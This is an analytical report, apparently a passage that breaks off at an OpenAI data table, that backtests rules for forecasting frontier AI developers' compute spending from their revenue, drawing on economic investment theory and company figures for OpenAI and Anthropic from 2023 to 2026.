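# Backtesting revenue-based forecasts of frontier AI compute spending, 2023–2026

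## What the backtest compares and why it matters for AI forecasts

Revenue-based forecasts of AI compute spending use AI developers' past revenue to estimate how much they will spend on compute. "Compute" means computing power, either the specialised chips that train AI models and run them for customers or the number of arithmetic operations those chips perform. Some forecasts of AI progress assume that a developer can put only a certain fraction of its past revenue into training, so compute cannot grow faster than revenue for long. A backtest checks such a rule by applying it to past years, using only the information available at the time, and comparing the forecast with what happened.

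The backtest runs from 2023, the first full year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to 2026. It covers spending by OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and the companies that built the largest training sites. Nobody appears to have published a backtest of this kind for AI developers, so the calculations here are original and carry the label "own calculation".

### Why a forecast of AI needs a forecast of spending

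A model's training compute is a simple product:

*training compute = dollars spent on training × operations per dollar*

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) treats the second term, hardware price performance, as the function that converts a budget in dollars into a budget in operations. Better algorithms then get more capability out of each operation. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the economy had the same structure. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra multiplied the price of compute, the willingness to pay for it and algorithmic progress.

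Spending has grown faster than performance per dollar, the other term in the product. The compute used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying those two rates gives 5.2, close to the growth in compute, and spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale (own calculation; the periods do not match exactly).

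Sceptics of short timelines noticed this dependence early. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues partly from a slowdown in spending. Google's 2022 language model PaLM cost perhaps a million times as much as AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the deep learning boom. Another increase of that size would cost about $1 trillion, more than the semiconductor market at the time.

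Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. They converted OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030 into operations and used the result in a model of the "time horizon". This is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. The slowdown delays the point at which AI systems can complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. The dates start from a trend in which the horizon doubled every seven months, and the model excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more compute, so the length of the delay is more useful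 than the dates. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative.

An AI forecast can be wrong even if its spending forecast is accurate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's work and on a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson, says both predicted the growth of spending fairly closely. Their large error was on algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%.

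### Two views of what sets the budget

On one view, past revenue limits what a developer can spend. Outside funding can cover a shortfall for a while, but it is limited. Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, extrapolated the growth in funding at OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and found that by July 2027 the three would have raised the equivalent of more than 60% of all venture capital under management in the United States. Past some such point, further growth in spending has to be funded by sales.

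The rival view is that developers buy compute for the revenue they expect, and investors cover the gap until it comes. A commenter on Heninger's post made a similar objection, arguing that spending will mostly depend on what companies can raise, even if that sum is out of line with current revenue, so comparing spending with revenue is of little use. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, is compatible with both positions. It calls investment the largest uncertainty for compute growth, partly because companies can invest far ahead of returns. It also notes that if revenue kept growing at its recent pace, developers would see clear evidence of value before each new scale-up.

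Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave reasons both for and against forecasting compute spending from revenue in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Fortune (2026) covered on 14 February. Anthropic has to reserve data centers one to two years before it uses them, so it must guess future demand when it buys. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year. On that trend it could have ordered $1 trillion a year of compute for the end of 2027, but Amodei said he would not, because revenue of only $800 billion would then bankrupt the company. He said a developer first decides how much compute to buy, and demand later determines how much of it goes to customers and how much is left for research. That is a difficulty for any rule that starts from last year's sales. But he also said that a developer without revenue could not raise money or sign compute deals. Revenue matters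 in his account, though perhaps more as evidence for investors than as a source of cash.

Economists have argued over the same question for a century. Firms that budget research as a percentage of sales follow the simplest version of the revenue view. The accelerator theory, which John Maurice Clark set out in 1917, ties investment to the change in sales and not to their level: a firm that needs $2 of equipment for each $1 of yearly sales buys $2 of new equipment when sales rise by $1, and only replacements when sales stand still. Cash-flow theories begin with the price of outside finance. Lenders and shareholders know less about a project than its managers do and charge for the risk, so a firm invests more in years when its own business brings in cash. Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen found that pattern among American manufacturers in 1988. James Tobin's q, from 1969, belongs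 to the other camp. It is the market value of a firm's capital divided by the cost of replacing that capital. When q is above 1, a dollar of new equipment adds more than a dollar to the firm's value, and the firm should invest whatever it sold last year. (Strictly, the test applies to the next dollar of capital, whose value nobody can read off the stock market.)

Data rarely distinguish these theories cleanly, because a good year gives a firm both more cash and better prospects. Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales argued in 1997 that a close link between cash flow and investment does not show that a firm is short of finance. This problem is acute for AI developers. If revenue triples and compute spending then triples, the revenue may have paid for the compute, or investors may have paid for it because the revenue growth encouraged them. Spending far above revenue is easier to interpret, since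 the excess must have been funded from another source.

### What counts as revenue, and what counts as spending

Booked revenue is the revenue a company records in its accounts for a finished period. A run rate is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. The two are nearly the same for a company that grows slowly, but can differ widely for one that grows fast. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If it rose steadily, the company booked between $2.25 billion and $7.5 billion in those three months (own calculation). Heninger prefers booked revenue because companies publish run rates for only some months, which are probably not random. Reports can easily confuse the two measures. Amodei spoke of about $10 billion in annualized revenue at the beginning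 of 2026, but Fortune described 2026 as "tracking around $10 billion", which a reader could take to mean the year's sales.

Spending can refer to five different quantities. *Total compute spending* is what a developer pays in a year for computing across research, training and serving customers. *Research compute* is the part of that spending that goes to experiments, data generation and training. The *final training run* is the run that produces a released model, excluding the experiments before it. *Cluster cost* is the up-front capital cost of the chips, buildings and equipment at one large training site. *Capital expenditure*, or capex, is a company's yearly spending on long-lived assets such as data centers.

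A hypothetical company shows how much these figures can differ. Last year it booked $4 billion in revenue, and in December it took in $500 million, an annualized run rate of $6 billion. This year it pays $8 billion for compute, including $6 billion to rent one large cluster that a cloud company built for $20 billion. It trains its new model on that cluster for a month, which accounts for $500 million of the rent. The company also spends $1 billion on its own servers and buildings.

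| Measure of this year's spending | Amount | Ratio to last year's booked revenue ($4 billion) | Ratio to December run rate ($6 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute spending | $8 billion | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Final training run | $0.5 billion | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Cluster cost | $20 billion | 5.0 | 3.33 |
| The company's own capex | $1 billion | 0.25 | 0.17 |

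Depending on the row and column used, the same company in the same year spends either an eighth of its revenue or five times its revenue. The claim that developers "spend half their revenue on training" is therefore ambiguous without the row and column it refers to.

A cluster costs far more than a run because it serves for years, while a run occupies it for weeks or months. Epoch AI projects that the hardware for the largest models of 2030 will cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while each model's share of the depreciation will be billions. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) converts between the two kinds of figure with a payback condition, which requires yearly AI revenue to cover the capex divided by the equipment's useful life, plus running costs and the cost of capital. If the invented $20 billion cluster lasts five years, costs $0.8 billion a year to run and ties up capital at 6%,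 its owner needs 4 + 0.8 + 1.2 = $6 billion a year, which equals the rent.

Capex misleads in a different way. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts large technology companies' capex at $245 billion in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, much of it for data centers. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, as Epoch AI notes, so the chips they use appear in the capex of Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Adding a developer's compute bill to its cloud provider's capex would count the same chips twice. According to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), most large American companies also buy AI through cloud services, which leaves their use of it largely disconnected from their capex.

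### Measuring the error

The underprediction factor is actual spending divided by forecast spending, so a factor above 1 means the forecast was too low and a factor below 1 means it was too high. Suppose a rule sets the forecast for the invented company at half of last year's booked revenue, or $2 billion. The factor is 4 if actual spending means total compute spending, 2.5 if it means research compute, and 10 if it means cluster cost. If it means only the final training run, the factor is 0.25, so the same forecast is four times too high.

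Ratios between forecast and actual spending suit quantities that multiply from year to year. A $3 billion miss is large when a company spends $4 billion but small when it spends $50 billion. Averaging percentage errors favours rules that forecast low, because a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100% of actual spending, while one that is too high can be wrong by any amount. Ratios of 4 and 0.25 are misses of equal size in opposite directions, and a geometric mean gives them equal weight.

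Ratio errors in spending also carry over unchanged to AI compute forecasts. Compute equals dollars times operations per dollar, so a budget that is too low by a factor of 4 makes the compute estimate too low by a factor of 4, provided the price is right. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year, that budget is about 13 months behind actual spending, and one that is too low by a factor of 10 is about 22 months behind (own calculation: the logarithm of the factor divided by the logarithm of 3.5, in years). A wrong growth rate does more harm than a wrong starting level. A forecaster who expects spending to double each year when it grows 3.5-fold is too low by a factor of 5.4 after three years.

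### What three or four years of data can show

Each company has only three or four yearly observations. A rule that was equally likely to come out too high or too low each year, independently, would still come out too low four years running one time in sixteen (6.25%, own calculation). Even an unbroken run of underestimates would therefore not pass the usual 5% significance test. OpenAI and Anthropic also can't be treated as two separate experiments, since they drew on the same investment boom and some of the same cloud suppliers. Epoch AI declines to draw stable trendlines from its own compute estimates over this period, and notes that Nvidia's sales of AI chips jumped in 2023 before settling to growth of about 70% a year.

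The size of a rule's misses is more informative than their number. If actual spending is five times the forecast year after year, no plausible error in the reported figures would make the rule correct as stated. But if two rules miss by factors of 1.2 and 1.4, a revision to the figures could reverse their ranking, because figures for private companies come largely from press reports and estimates. A backtest can also show whether the ratio of spending to revenue held steady, as a constant-fraction rule requires. It cannot show how developers behave when revenue falls, because neither company's revenue fell in any year between 2023 and 2026.

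## Choosing the revenue-tied rules to test

People who tie AI spending to revenue rarely write the relationship as an equation. A backtest needs one because "spending follows revenue" can mean that spending stays at a fixed ratio to revenue, that it grows as fast as revenue, or only that it rises when revenue rises. The backtest uses a separate rule for each reading and adds a fourth forecast that ignores revenue.

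### The four rules

In the formulas, B(t) is spending in year t and R(t) is revenue in year t. At the start of year t, the forecaster has figures up to year t−1. To show how much the rules' forecasts can differ, the table applies them to an invented company. Over the last two years, its revenue rose from $2 billion to $5 billion and its spending rose from $2 billion to $6 billion. It then spends $10 billion in year t.

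| Rule | Formula | Forecast | Underprediction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, s = 0.2 | B(t) = s × R(t−1) | $1 billion | 10 |
| Fixed share, s = 0.5 | same | $2.5 billion | 4 |
| Fixed share, s = 1 | same | $5 billion | 2 |
| Carried-forward ratio | B(t) = [B(t−1) / R(t−2)] × R(t−1) | $15 billion | 0.67 |
| Accelerator, v = 1 | B(t) = B(t−1) + v × [R(t−1) − R(t−2)] | $9 billion | 1.11 |
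| Accelerator, v = 2 | same | $12 billion | 0.83 |
| Trend benchmark | B(t) = B(t−1)² / B(t−2) | $18 billion | 0.56 |

The fixed-share rule forecasts the level of spending. Its three versions differ only in scale, so the factor for s = 0.2 is always five times the factor for s = 1.

Under the carried-forward ratio, spending grows this year by the same factor as revenue grew last year, since dividing both sides of the formula by B(t−1) gives B(t) / B(t−1) = R(t−1) / R(t−2). Because the rule starts from last year's spending, including the part that investors paid for, it can forecast well for a company that spends many times its revenue, provided the multiple holds steady.

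The accelerator adds v dollars of spending for each dollar of the latest increase in revenue. At v = 1, all of the new revenue goes into extra compute, and v = 2 is the ratio in the earlier illustration of Clark's theory. Neither value comes from data on AI developers. When revenue is small relative to spending, the rule's forecast stays close to last year's budget for any reasonable v.

The trend benchmark repeats last year's growth factor. A revenue-tied rule that cannot beat it adds nothing to the forecast, at least for that company and period. The benchmark and the carried-forward ratio give the same forecast whenever last year's spending and revenue grew equally fast, so the two can be compared only on years when those growth rates differed. The benchmark also needs two earlier years of spending, while a fixed share needs only one earlier year of revenue, so a fair ranking has to leave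 out years for which some rules lack the data.

### What share of revenue to assume

The obvious precedent for s is the share of sales that large companies spend on research and development. Three technology companies and three drug companies give a fair idea of the range. The shares below were calculated for this report from audited annual reports. Microsoft's fiscal years end in June.

| Company | R&D share of sales, 2022 | R&D share of sales, 2024 |
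|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 14% | 14% |
| Microsoft | 12% | 12% |
| Meta | 30% | 27% |
| Eli Lilly | 25% | 24% |
| Merck | 23% | 28% |
| Pfizer | 11% | 17% |

The simple average is 19% for 2022 and 20% for 2024, so s = 0.2. The 2022 column matters more for a backtest because a forecaster could have had those figures by early 2023. Single years can mislead. For example, Merck's share jumped to 51% in 2023, mainly because the company counted the cost of buying other firms' drug programs as research.

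These percentages differ from s in two ways. They include salaries, laboratories and clinical trials, so 20% is generous for research compute alone. They also measure research spending against the same year's sales, while the rule uses last year's. The difference is trivial for a company that grows 5% a year, but not for an AI developer. If a company spends a share *a* of this year's revenue, and revenue has grown by a factor *g*, then s = a × g. A developer that spends 20% of current revenue while revenue triples spends 0.6 times last year's revenue (own calculation), which is one reason to include s = 0.5.

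At s = 1, compute spending equals all of last year's revenue. This is already an extreme assumption for research compute, but less so for total compute spending, which includes the cost of serving customers. A company with growing revenue could spend even more without outside money. If revenue triples, this year's sales could in principle pay for compute worth three times last year's revenue.

### Arguments that revenue limits or funds compute

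In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, Nesov projects the cost of the largest AI training systems. Those of 2024, with about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, cost $4–5 billion to build. The site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI was to use in 2026 would cost $22–35 billion, roughly six times as much. Two more increases of that size would bring the cost to $150 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $900 billion in 2030. By then developers would have to pool their resources or stop scaling up, unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

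Once budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as hardware got cheaper. Nesov estimates that growth at 2.2-fold every two years, compared with about 14-fold while budgets are also rising, which makes the exponential growth rate about 3.3 times lower. He expects the slowdown in 2027–2029.

That argument contains no revenue share, but one can be calculated from an answer to another LessWrong question, *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains*. It suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could each grow to about $100 billion in revenue through wider adoption, even if their models remained close to what was already available. A gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs $40–50 billion to build, or $10–15 billion a year to use under a long contract, so each company might afford about 5 gigawatts. That would cost $50–75 billion a year, or 50–75% of revenue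 (own calculation).

According to the same answer, if the trend in training systems continues, each company would need 5 gigawatts in a single system by 2028, not counting capacity for serving customers. A company that split its capacity evenly between training and serving customers would need 10 gigawatts and, at the same proportions, about $200 billion in revenue (own calculation).

Both arguments describe a limit that takes effect late in the decade. Nesov's cost trend continues unbroken through 2026, so if a fixed-share forecast falls far short in 2023–2026, that is evidence against assuming the limit already applied, not against Nesov's argument. The 50–75% is a share of same-year revenue at a company whose fastest growth is probably over.

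Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt* (2026), has proposed a rule based on profit instead of sales. He estimates that compute costs $10–15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic earns up to $50 million in revenue per megawatt, and says the company can spend all the profit on training. At $50 million per megawatt, training could take 70–80% of revenue, before salaries and other costs (own calculation).

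The share depends on the profit margin, which has swung widely. According to Tunguz, Anthropic paid $1.94 for compute for every $1 of revenue in 2024, a gross margin of −94%, and reached a margin of 40–50% in 2025. Patel's rule would have given Anthropic a negative training budget in 2024, when it released several new models. Patel was describing what Anthropic can do now, so this doesn't refute his rule, but a constant s can't represent a share that changes so much in two years.

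OpenAI's own account is the best-known statement of the revenue view. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), describes a cycle in which compute leads to better models, better models bring in users, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." But she also argues in the post that revenue follows compute, and that more capacity would have brought in customers and money sooner. OpenAI's compute and revenue run rate both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, which one would expect whichever drives the other.

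Friar also writes that OpenAI has to commit to compute years in advance, and that it releases capital in tranches as demand appears. In a later post, *The work now within reach*, she lists three forward-looking tests for an investment: the demand it can serve, how soon it becomes productive, and whether the returns justify the capital. According to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), adoption brings in both revenue and "visibility into demand," which is closer to Amodei's idea of revenue as evidence for investors. None of the three posts gives a share, a lag or a ceiling, so no spending figure could contradict them. A company that needs to raise money also has an obvious interest in describing its spending as paid for by customers.

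### Asking what revenue would justify the spending

In *AI's $200B Question*, published in September 2023, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, ran the calculation in reverse. He started with Nvidia's sales of AI chips, which were heading for $50 billion a year. He doubled that figure because running a chip in a data center costs about as much as the chip itself. He doubled it again so that the business using the chip could earn a 50% margin. One year's chips would therefore have to bring in $200 billion over their lifetime.

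To estimate how much of that revenue might exist, Cahn assigned $10 billion a year in AI revenue to each of Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, $5 billion to each of six other companies, and $1 billion to OpenAI. He called these dummy figures and thought them extremely generous. They add up to $71 billion, which leaves $129 billion unexplained (own calculation). Cahn put the gap at more than $125 billion.

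In June 2024, Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* applied the same formula to a higher forecast of Nvidia's sales and reached $600 billion, with a shortfall of $500 billion. Cahn updated the figure again in July 2026 in *AI's $1.5T Question*. He doubled the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expected the largest cloud companies to spend on data centers that year. The result, $1.5 trillion, matched the one from chip sales. He called this rough calculation "consistent and predictive," but warned that the version based on Nvidia's chips would increasingly come out too low as memory prices rose and buyers turned to other chips.

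In Cahn's formula, R is revenue that the chips have yet to earn, whereas the fixed-share rule uses revenue already in the accounts. The two are easy to confuse because required revenue of twice the data center cost looks like s = 0.5. Applied to the $71 billion that Cahn allowed for in 2023, a share of one half would have put data center spending at about $36 billion and chip purchases at about $18 billion. Nvidia's sales were on course to reach an annual rate of nearly three times that by the end of the year (own calculations). The formula would therefore have forecast spending very poorly, but Cahn never offered it as a forecast. He thought the industry was overbuilding, which means spending more than revenue would justify.

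His critics replied that chips are like railroads, where traffic arrives after the tracks are built. Cahn mostly agreed, but noted that the owner of a railroad between two cities has some control over prices, while computing sold by the hour is becoming a commodity. Chips also lose value quickly as better ones arrive, and many railroad investors lost their money anyway. These are good reasons to doubt the returns, but they are little help in predicting how much developers will spend, because money that investors lose on data centers still counts as spending.

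The size of the hole is also questionable. Cahn compared the revenue needed over the chips' lifetime with revenue in a single year. If the chips last four years, the 2023 purchases needed to earn only $50 billion a year, less than the $71 billion he had allowed for. His comparison would be exact after four years of level spending, when four batches of chips would each need to earn $50 billion a year, or $200 billion in total (own calculation).

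The Business Times' *The trillion-dollar question behind the AI trade*, an opinion piece from November 2026, also starts from $750 billion a year of AI investment, but its assumptions imply twice Cahn's revenue requirement. It spreads the cost over six years, adds other operating costs at twice the depreciation, and allows a 25% operating margin. If investment continues at that rate from 2027, yearly costs reach $2.25 trillion by the early 2030s. Covering them at that margin takes $3 trillion in yearly revenue (own calculation).

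### Choices of measurement that can decide the result

Using a run rate instead of booked revenue raises every fixed-share forecast for a growing company. If revenue triples over a year at a steady monthly pace, December's run rate is 1.6 times the year's booked revenue; if revenue grows tenfold, it is 2.3 times as high (own calculations). A forecast that is half of actual spending when based on booked revenue could therefore be slightly too high when based on the run rate.

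Companies also book revenue differently. When a customer buys model access through a cloud platform, OpenAI records only the part the platform passes on, while Anthropic records the full price, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). If the customer pays $100 and the platform passes on $70, a fixed-share forecast is 43% higher under Anthropic's method than under OpenAI's (own calculation).

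The carried-forward ratio largely avoids both problems. Its formula has revenue once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so anything that inflates every year's revenue by the same proportion cancels out. The inflation doesn't fully cancel if the proportion changes, for example because growth speeds up or more sales move to cloud platforms.

The lag between revenue and spending matters even more. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, estimated that other companies, mostly Amazon and Microsoft, were spending about $100 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 on behalf of OpenAI and Anthropic. The two developers were on track to earn about $20 billion that year, so he put the ratio of spending to revenue at 5. Their revenue had been tripling every year, so the same spending is about 15 times their 2024 revenue and about 45 times their 2023 revenue (own calculation).

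A two-year lag would also be reasonable, since Anthropic reserves data centers one to two years ahead. The backtest uses a one-year lag, which favors the fixed-share rule because the revenue in the formula is more recent. If the rule still underpredicts spending by a wide margin, a longer lag would widen it.

The last choice is whether a rule should cover one company or the whole industry. OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half, by Epoch AI's estimate. Industry-wide capital expenditure therefore includes a lot of equipment that frontier developers don't use. Some of it belongs to companies that can pay for it with revenue from advertising or online retail, which measures of AI revenue don't include.

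A claim about what a developer can afford is better tested on company figures than on industry totals. Industry revenue was running at around $175 billion a year in June 2026, according to an estimate by the research group Exponential View that Epoch AI cites. The $750 billion of expected data center spending is 4.3 times that (own calculation). The industry ratio could stay constant while OpenAI's doubled, or the reverse, because the two developers have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

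### How later data spoils a backtest

A forecaster can choose in advance what share of revenue goes to compute, or fit the share to historical data. Fitting is harmless as long as it uses only years earlier than the one being forecast. Forecasters call it look-ahead error when the fit includes the spending it is meant to predict.

Suppose a developer spends 1, 2 and 4 times its previous year's revenue in three successive years. One forecaster sets s = 1 after the first year and keeps it. Another sets s only after all three years are over, choosing 2, the geometric mean of the three ratios.

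| Year | Actual spending / last year's revenue | Factor, s = 1 set after year one | Factor, s = 2 fitted to all years | Factor, carried-forward ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | used to set s | 0.5 | no earlier ratio |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The late forecaster's factors have a geometric mean of exactly 1, so the rule looks unbiased, but only because the forecaster chose s to produce that result. Nobody at the end of year one could have known to pick 2. If the ratio doubles again in year four, the fitted rule will be too low by a factor of 4, and nothing in its record gives any warning of this. The carried-forward ratio is a similar rule that avoids hindsight, since it re-estimates the share every year from the latest ratio available at the time. It is still too low by a factor of 2 each year, because the ratio keeps doubling.

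A close fit between two rising series is even less reassuring. According to *The AI Infrastructure Buildout*, an analysis by the consultancy Creative Strategies, the previous year's demand for data centers explained virtually all the variation in the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure over the last decade. That may be true but of little use for forecasting, because two series can fit closely just because both are growing. For example, if two unrelated quantities grow 30% and 20% a year, either one "explains" 99% of the variation in the other over ten years (own calculation). A better test is whether capital expenditure grew unusually fast in the years following unusually fast growth in demand.

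Hindsight can also enter through the choice of companies. A forecaster in early 2023 could not have known that Anthropic would still matter in 2026. The backtest omits Inflection AI because it stopped competing to build frontier models. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. The backtest uses OpenAI and Anthropic, whose revenue grew and whose investors kept funding them, so the errors measured on them may not apply to developers in general.

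The choice of parameters also relies partly on hindsight. The 2022 research shares would have led to s = 0.2 at the time, and s = 1 is a round number that needs no data. The case for s = 0.5 is weaker because it relies on growth rates and cost estimates that became available later. Using all three shares in every year at least prevents anyone from selecting the most accurate one afterwards.

One kind of look-ahead is unavoidable because OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout 2023–2025, and many of the figures for those years became public months or years late. An outsider in January 2023 could not have estimated R(t−1) with any confidence. The backtest therefore measures how well each rule would have worked for someone who could see the companies' accounts. An outsider's forecasts would also have contained errors from the inputs.

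## Assembling the revenue and compute figures for OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts are now public. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, reports that the company publicly filed a Form S-1 on 26 October 2026. Companies must file this registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before offering shares to the public. An amendment on 2 November added results through September. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, leaves the "emerging growth company" box unchecked. Companies outside that category generally have to supply three years of audited income statements, in this case for 2023 to 2025. Quarterly figures in such filings are normally unaudited.

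OpenAI has so far filed only confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). OpenAI's figures come from leaked documents, testimony and outside estimates, so they are much less reliable than Anthropic's.

In the tables below, "audited" marks revenue from a company's filed and audited annual accounts. "Reported" marks figures from the company, a leak or a press account without a published audit. "Estimated" marks inferred figures, and "planned" marks spending that had not yet happened. Compute costs get the weaker label "reported" even in years with audited accounts, because Anthropic spreads them over three lines of its income statement and the total is disclosed separately.

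### Anthropic

| Year | Booked revenue | Year-end run rate | Total compute spending | Research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | close to zero (estimated) | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| 2023 | $41 million (audited) | $87 million, January 2024 (reported) | $433 million (reported) | $0.35 billion (estimated) |
| 2024 | $386 million (audited) | $1 billion (reported) | $2.4 billion (estimated) | $1.6 billion (estimated) |
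| 2025 | $4.585 billion (audited) | $9 billion (reported) | $7.33 billion (reported) | $4.1–4.6 billion (estimated) |
| 2026, January–September | $33.242 billion (reported) | $71 billion, 30 September (reported) | $18.808 billion (reported) | at least $5.9 billion by June (estimated) |
| 2026, full year | $53–56 billion (estimated) | no figure | $29–36 billion (estimated) | no figure |

Press accounts of Anthropic's IPO filing give its revenue for 2023 and 2024, and Sacra gives the later figures. These figures fit the twelvefold growth in 2025 that Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) describes. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, so its 2022 sales must have been very small. InterCapital, an investment firm, collected the run rates up to 2025. For 2026, The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) cites the filing for a run rate of $81 billion on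 31 October, up $10 billion from a month earlier.

The compute figure for 2023 comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and the one for 2025 comes from Reuters. The series has no figure for 2024, but Reuters describes the 2025 cost as a threefold rise, which implies a 2024 cost of $2.4 billion, or between $2.1 billion and $2.9 billion if "threefold" is rounded (own calculation).

Anthropic's payments to Amazon can be used to check the $2.4 billion estimate of its 2024 compute spending. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* (2025), published in Ed Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, cites a source with direct knowledge of billing. It puts Anthropic's Amazon cloud bill at $1.35 billion in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Anthropic's filing shows $4.381 billion of compute costs for the same nine months, so Amazon's share was 61%.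 If Amazon had the same share in 2024, the total that year was $2.2 billion (own calculation). A weaker source, AIgazine, cites internal projections that put 2024 server spending at about 600% of revenue, or $2.3 billion. The three estimates are close enough that $2.4 billion is probably within 20% of the true figure.

The full-year figures for 2026 include estimates for the last quarter. The lower estimate of Anthropic's compute spending for the year, $29 billion, assumes that it spends as much from October to December as it did from July to September. The higher estimate, $36 billion, uses the payments already under contract for the twelve months from October, which average $17.5 billion a quarter. For revenue, the lower estimate holds the run rate at October's level and the higher one raises it by $10 billion each month (own calculations).

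The accounts do not report research compute separately. Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides them. Tom's Hardware estimated the split by subtraction. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and free access to Claude cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The same subtraction for the first half of 2025 gives at least $1.20 billion out of $2.33 billion.

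For 2024, the gross margin gives a rough substitute. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reports a margin of −109%, including the cost of free users. Serving therefore cost 2.09 times revenue, about $0.8 billion, and the other $1.6 billion of compute went to research. The 2023 figure applies the same multiple to much smaller revenue. It can't be far wrong, because even if serving had cost twice as much, research would still have accounted for $260 million of the $433 million (own calculations).

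Before the filing, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving compute in 2025. The total, $6.8 billion, was 7% below the $7.33 billion in the filing. The table's range depends on how much of the $0.5 billion difference was research compute. The size of the difference also helps indicate how far to trust Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, which can't be checked against a filing.

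The relationship between revenue and compute spending changed faster within 2025 and 2026 than annual totals show. The quarterly figures below are our own calculations from the half-year totals in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026), the second-quarter growth rates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) and Sacra's figures for later quarters. The first row matches the $0.40 of revenue per compute dollar that Tom's Hardware reports directly from the filing.

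| Quarter | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | $0.67 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | $2.95 billion | $0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $2.08 |
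| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic links the rise in revenue per compute dollar to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Most of the compute it paid for in the first half of 2026 was therefore ordered between mid-2024 and mid-2025, when it earned less than $0.8 billion a quarter. That supports a lag of at least a year between revenue and spending. But according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), the compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of short-term capacity, which Anthropic buys when demand exceeds its reserved capacity. So about half of that quarter's bill followed demand within months.

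Anthropic's net losses are a poor guide to its spending. Its net loss in 2025 was $42 billion, but its operating loss was about $8 billion, on operating expenses of $12.65 billion. Most of the difference was a non-cash accounting charge of $34.3 billion. Anthropic had raised money through notes that investors can exchange for shares, and the value of what it owed them rose with its valuation. In the first nine months of 2026, the same kind of charge made up $94 billion of a $104 billion net loss, while the operating loss was $1.26 billion. Compute was the largest operating expense in both periods, making up 58% of the total in 2025 and 55% in the first nine months of 2026 (own calculation).

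### OpenAI

| Year | Booked revenue | Year-end run rate | Total compute spending | Research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $28 million (reported) | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| 2023 | $0.55–1.1 billion (estimated) | $2.0 billion (estimated) | $2 billion (estimated) | no figure |
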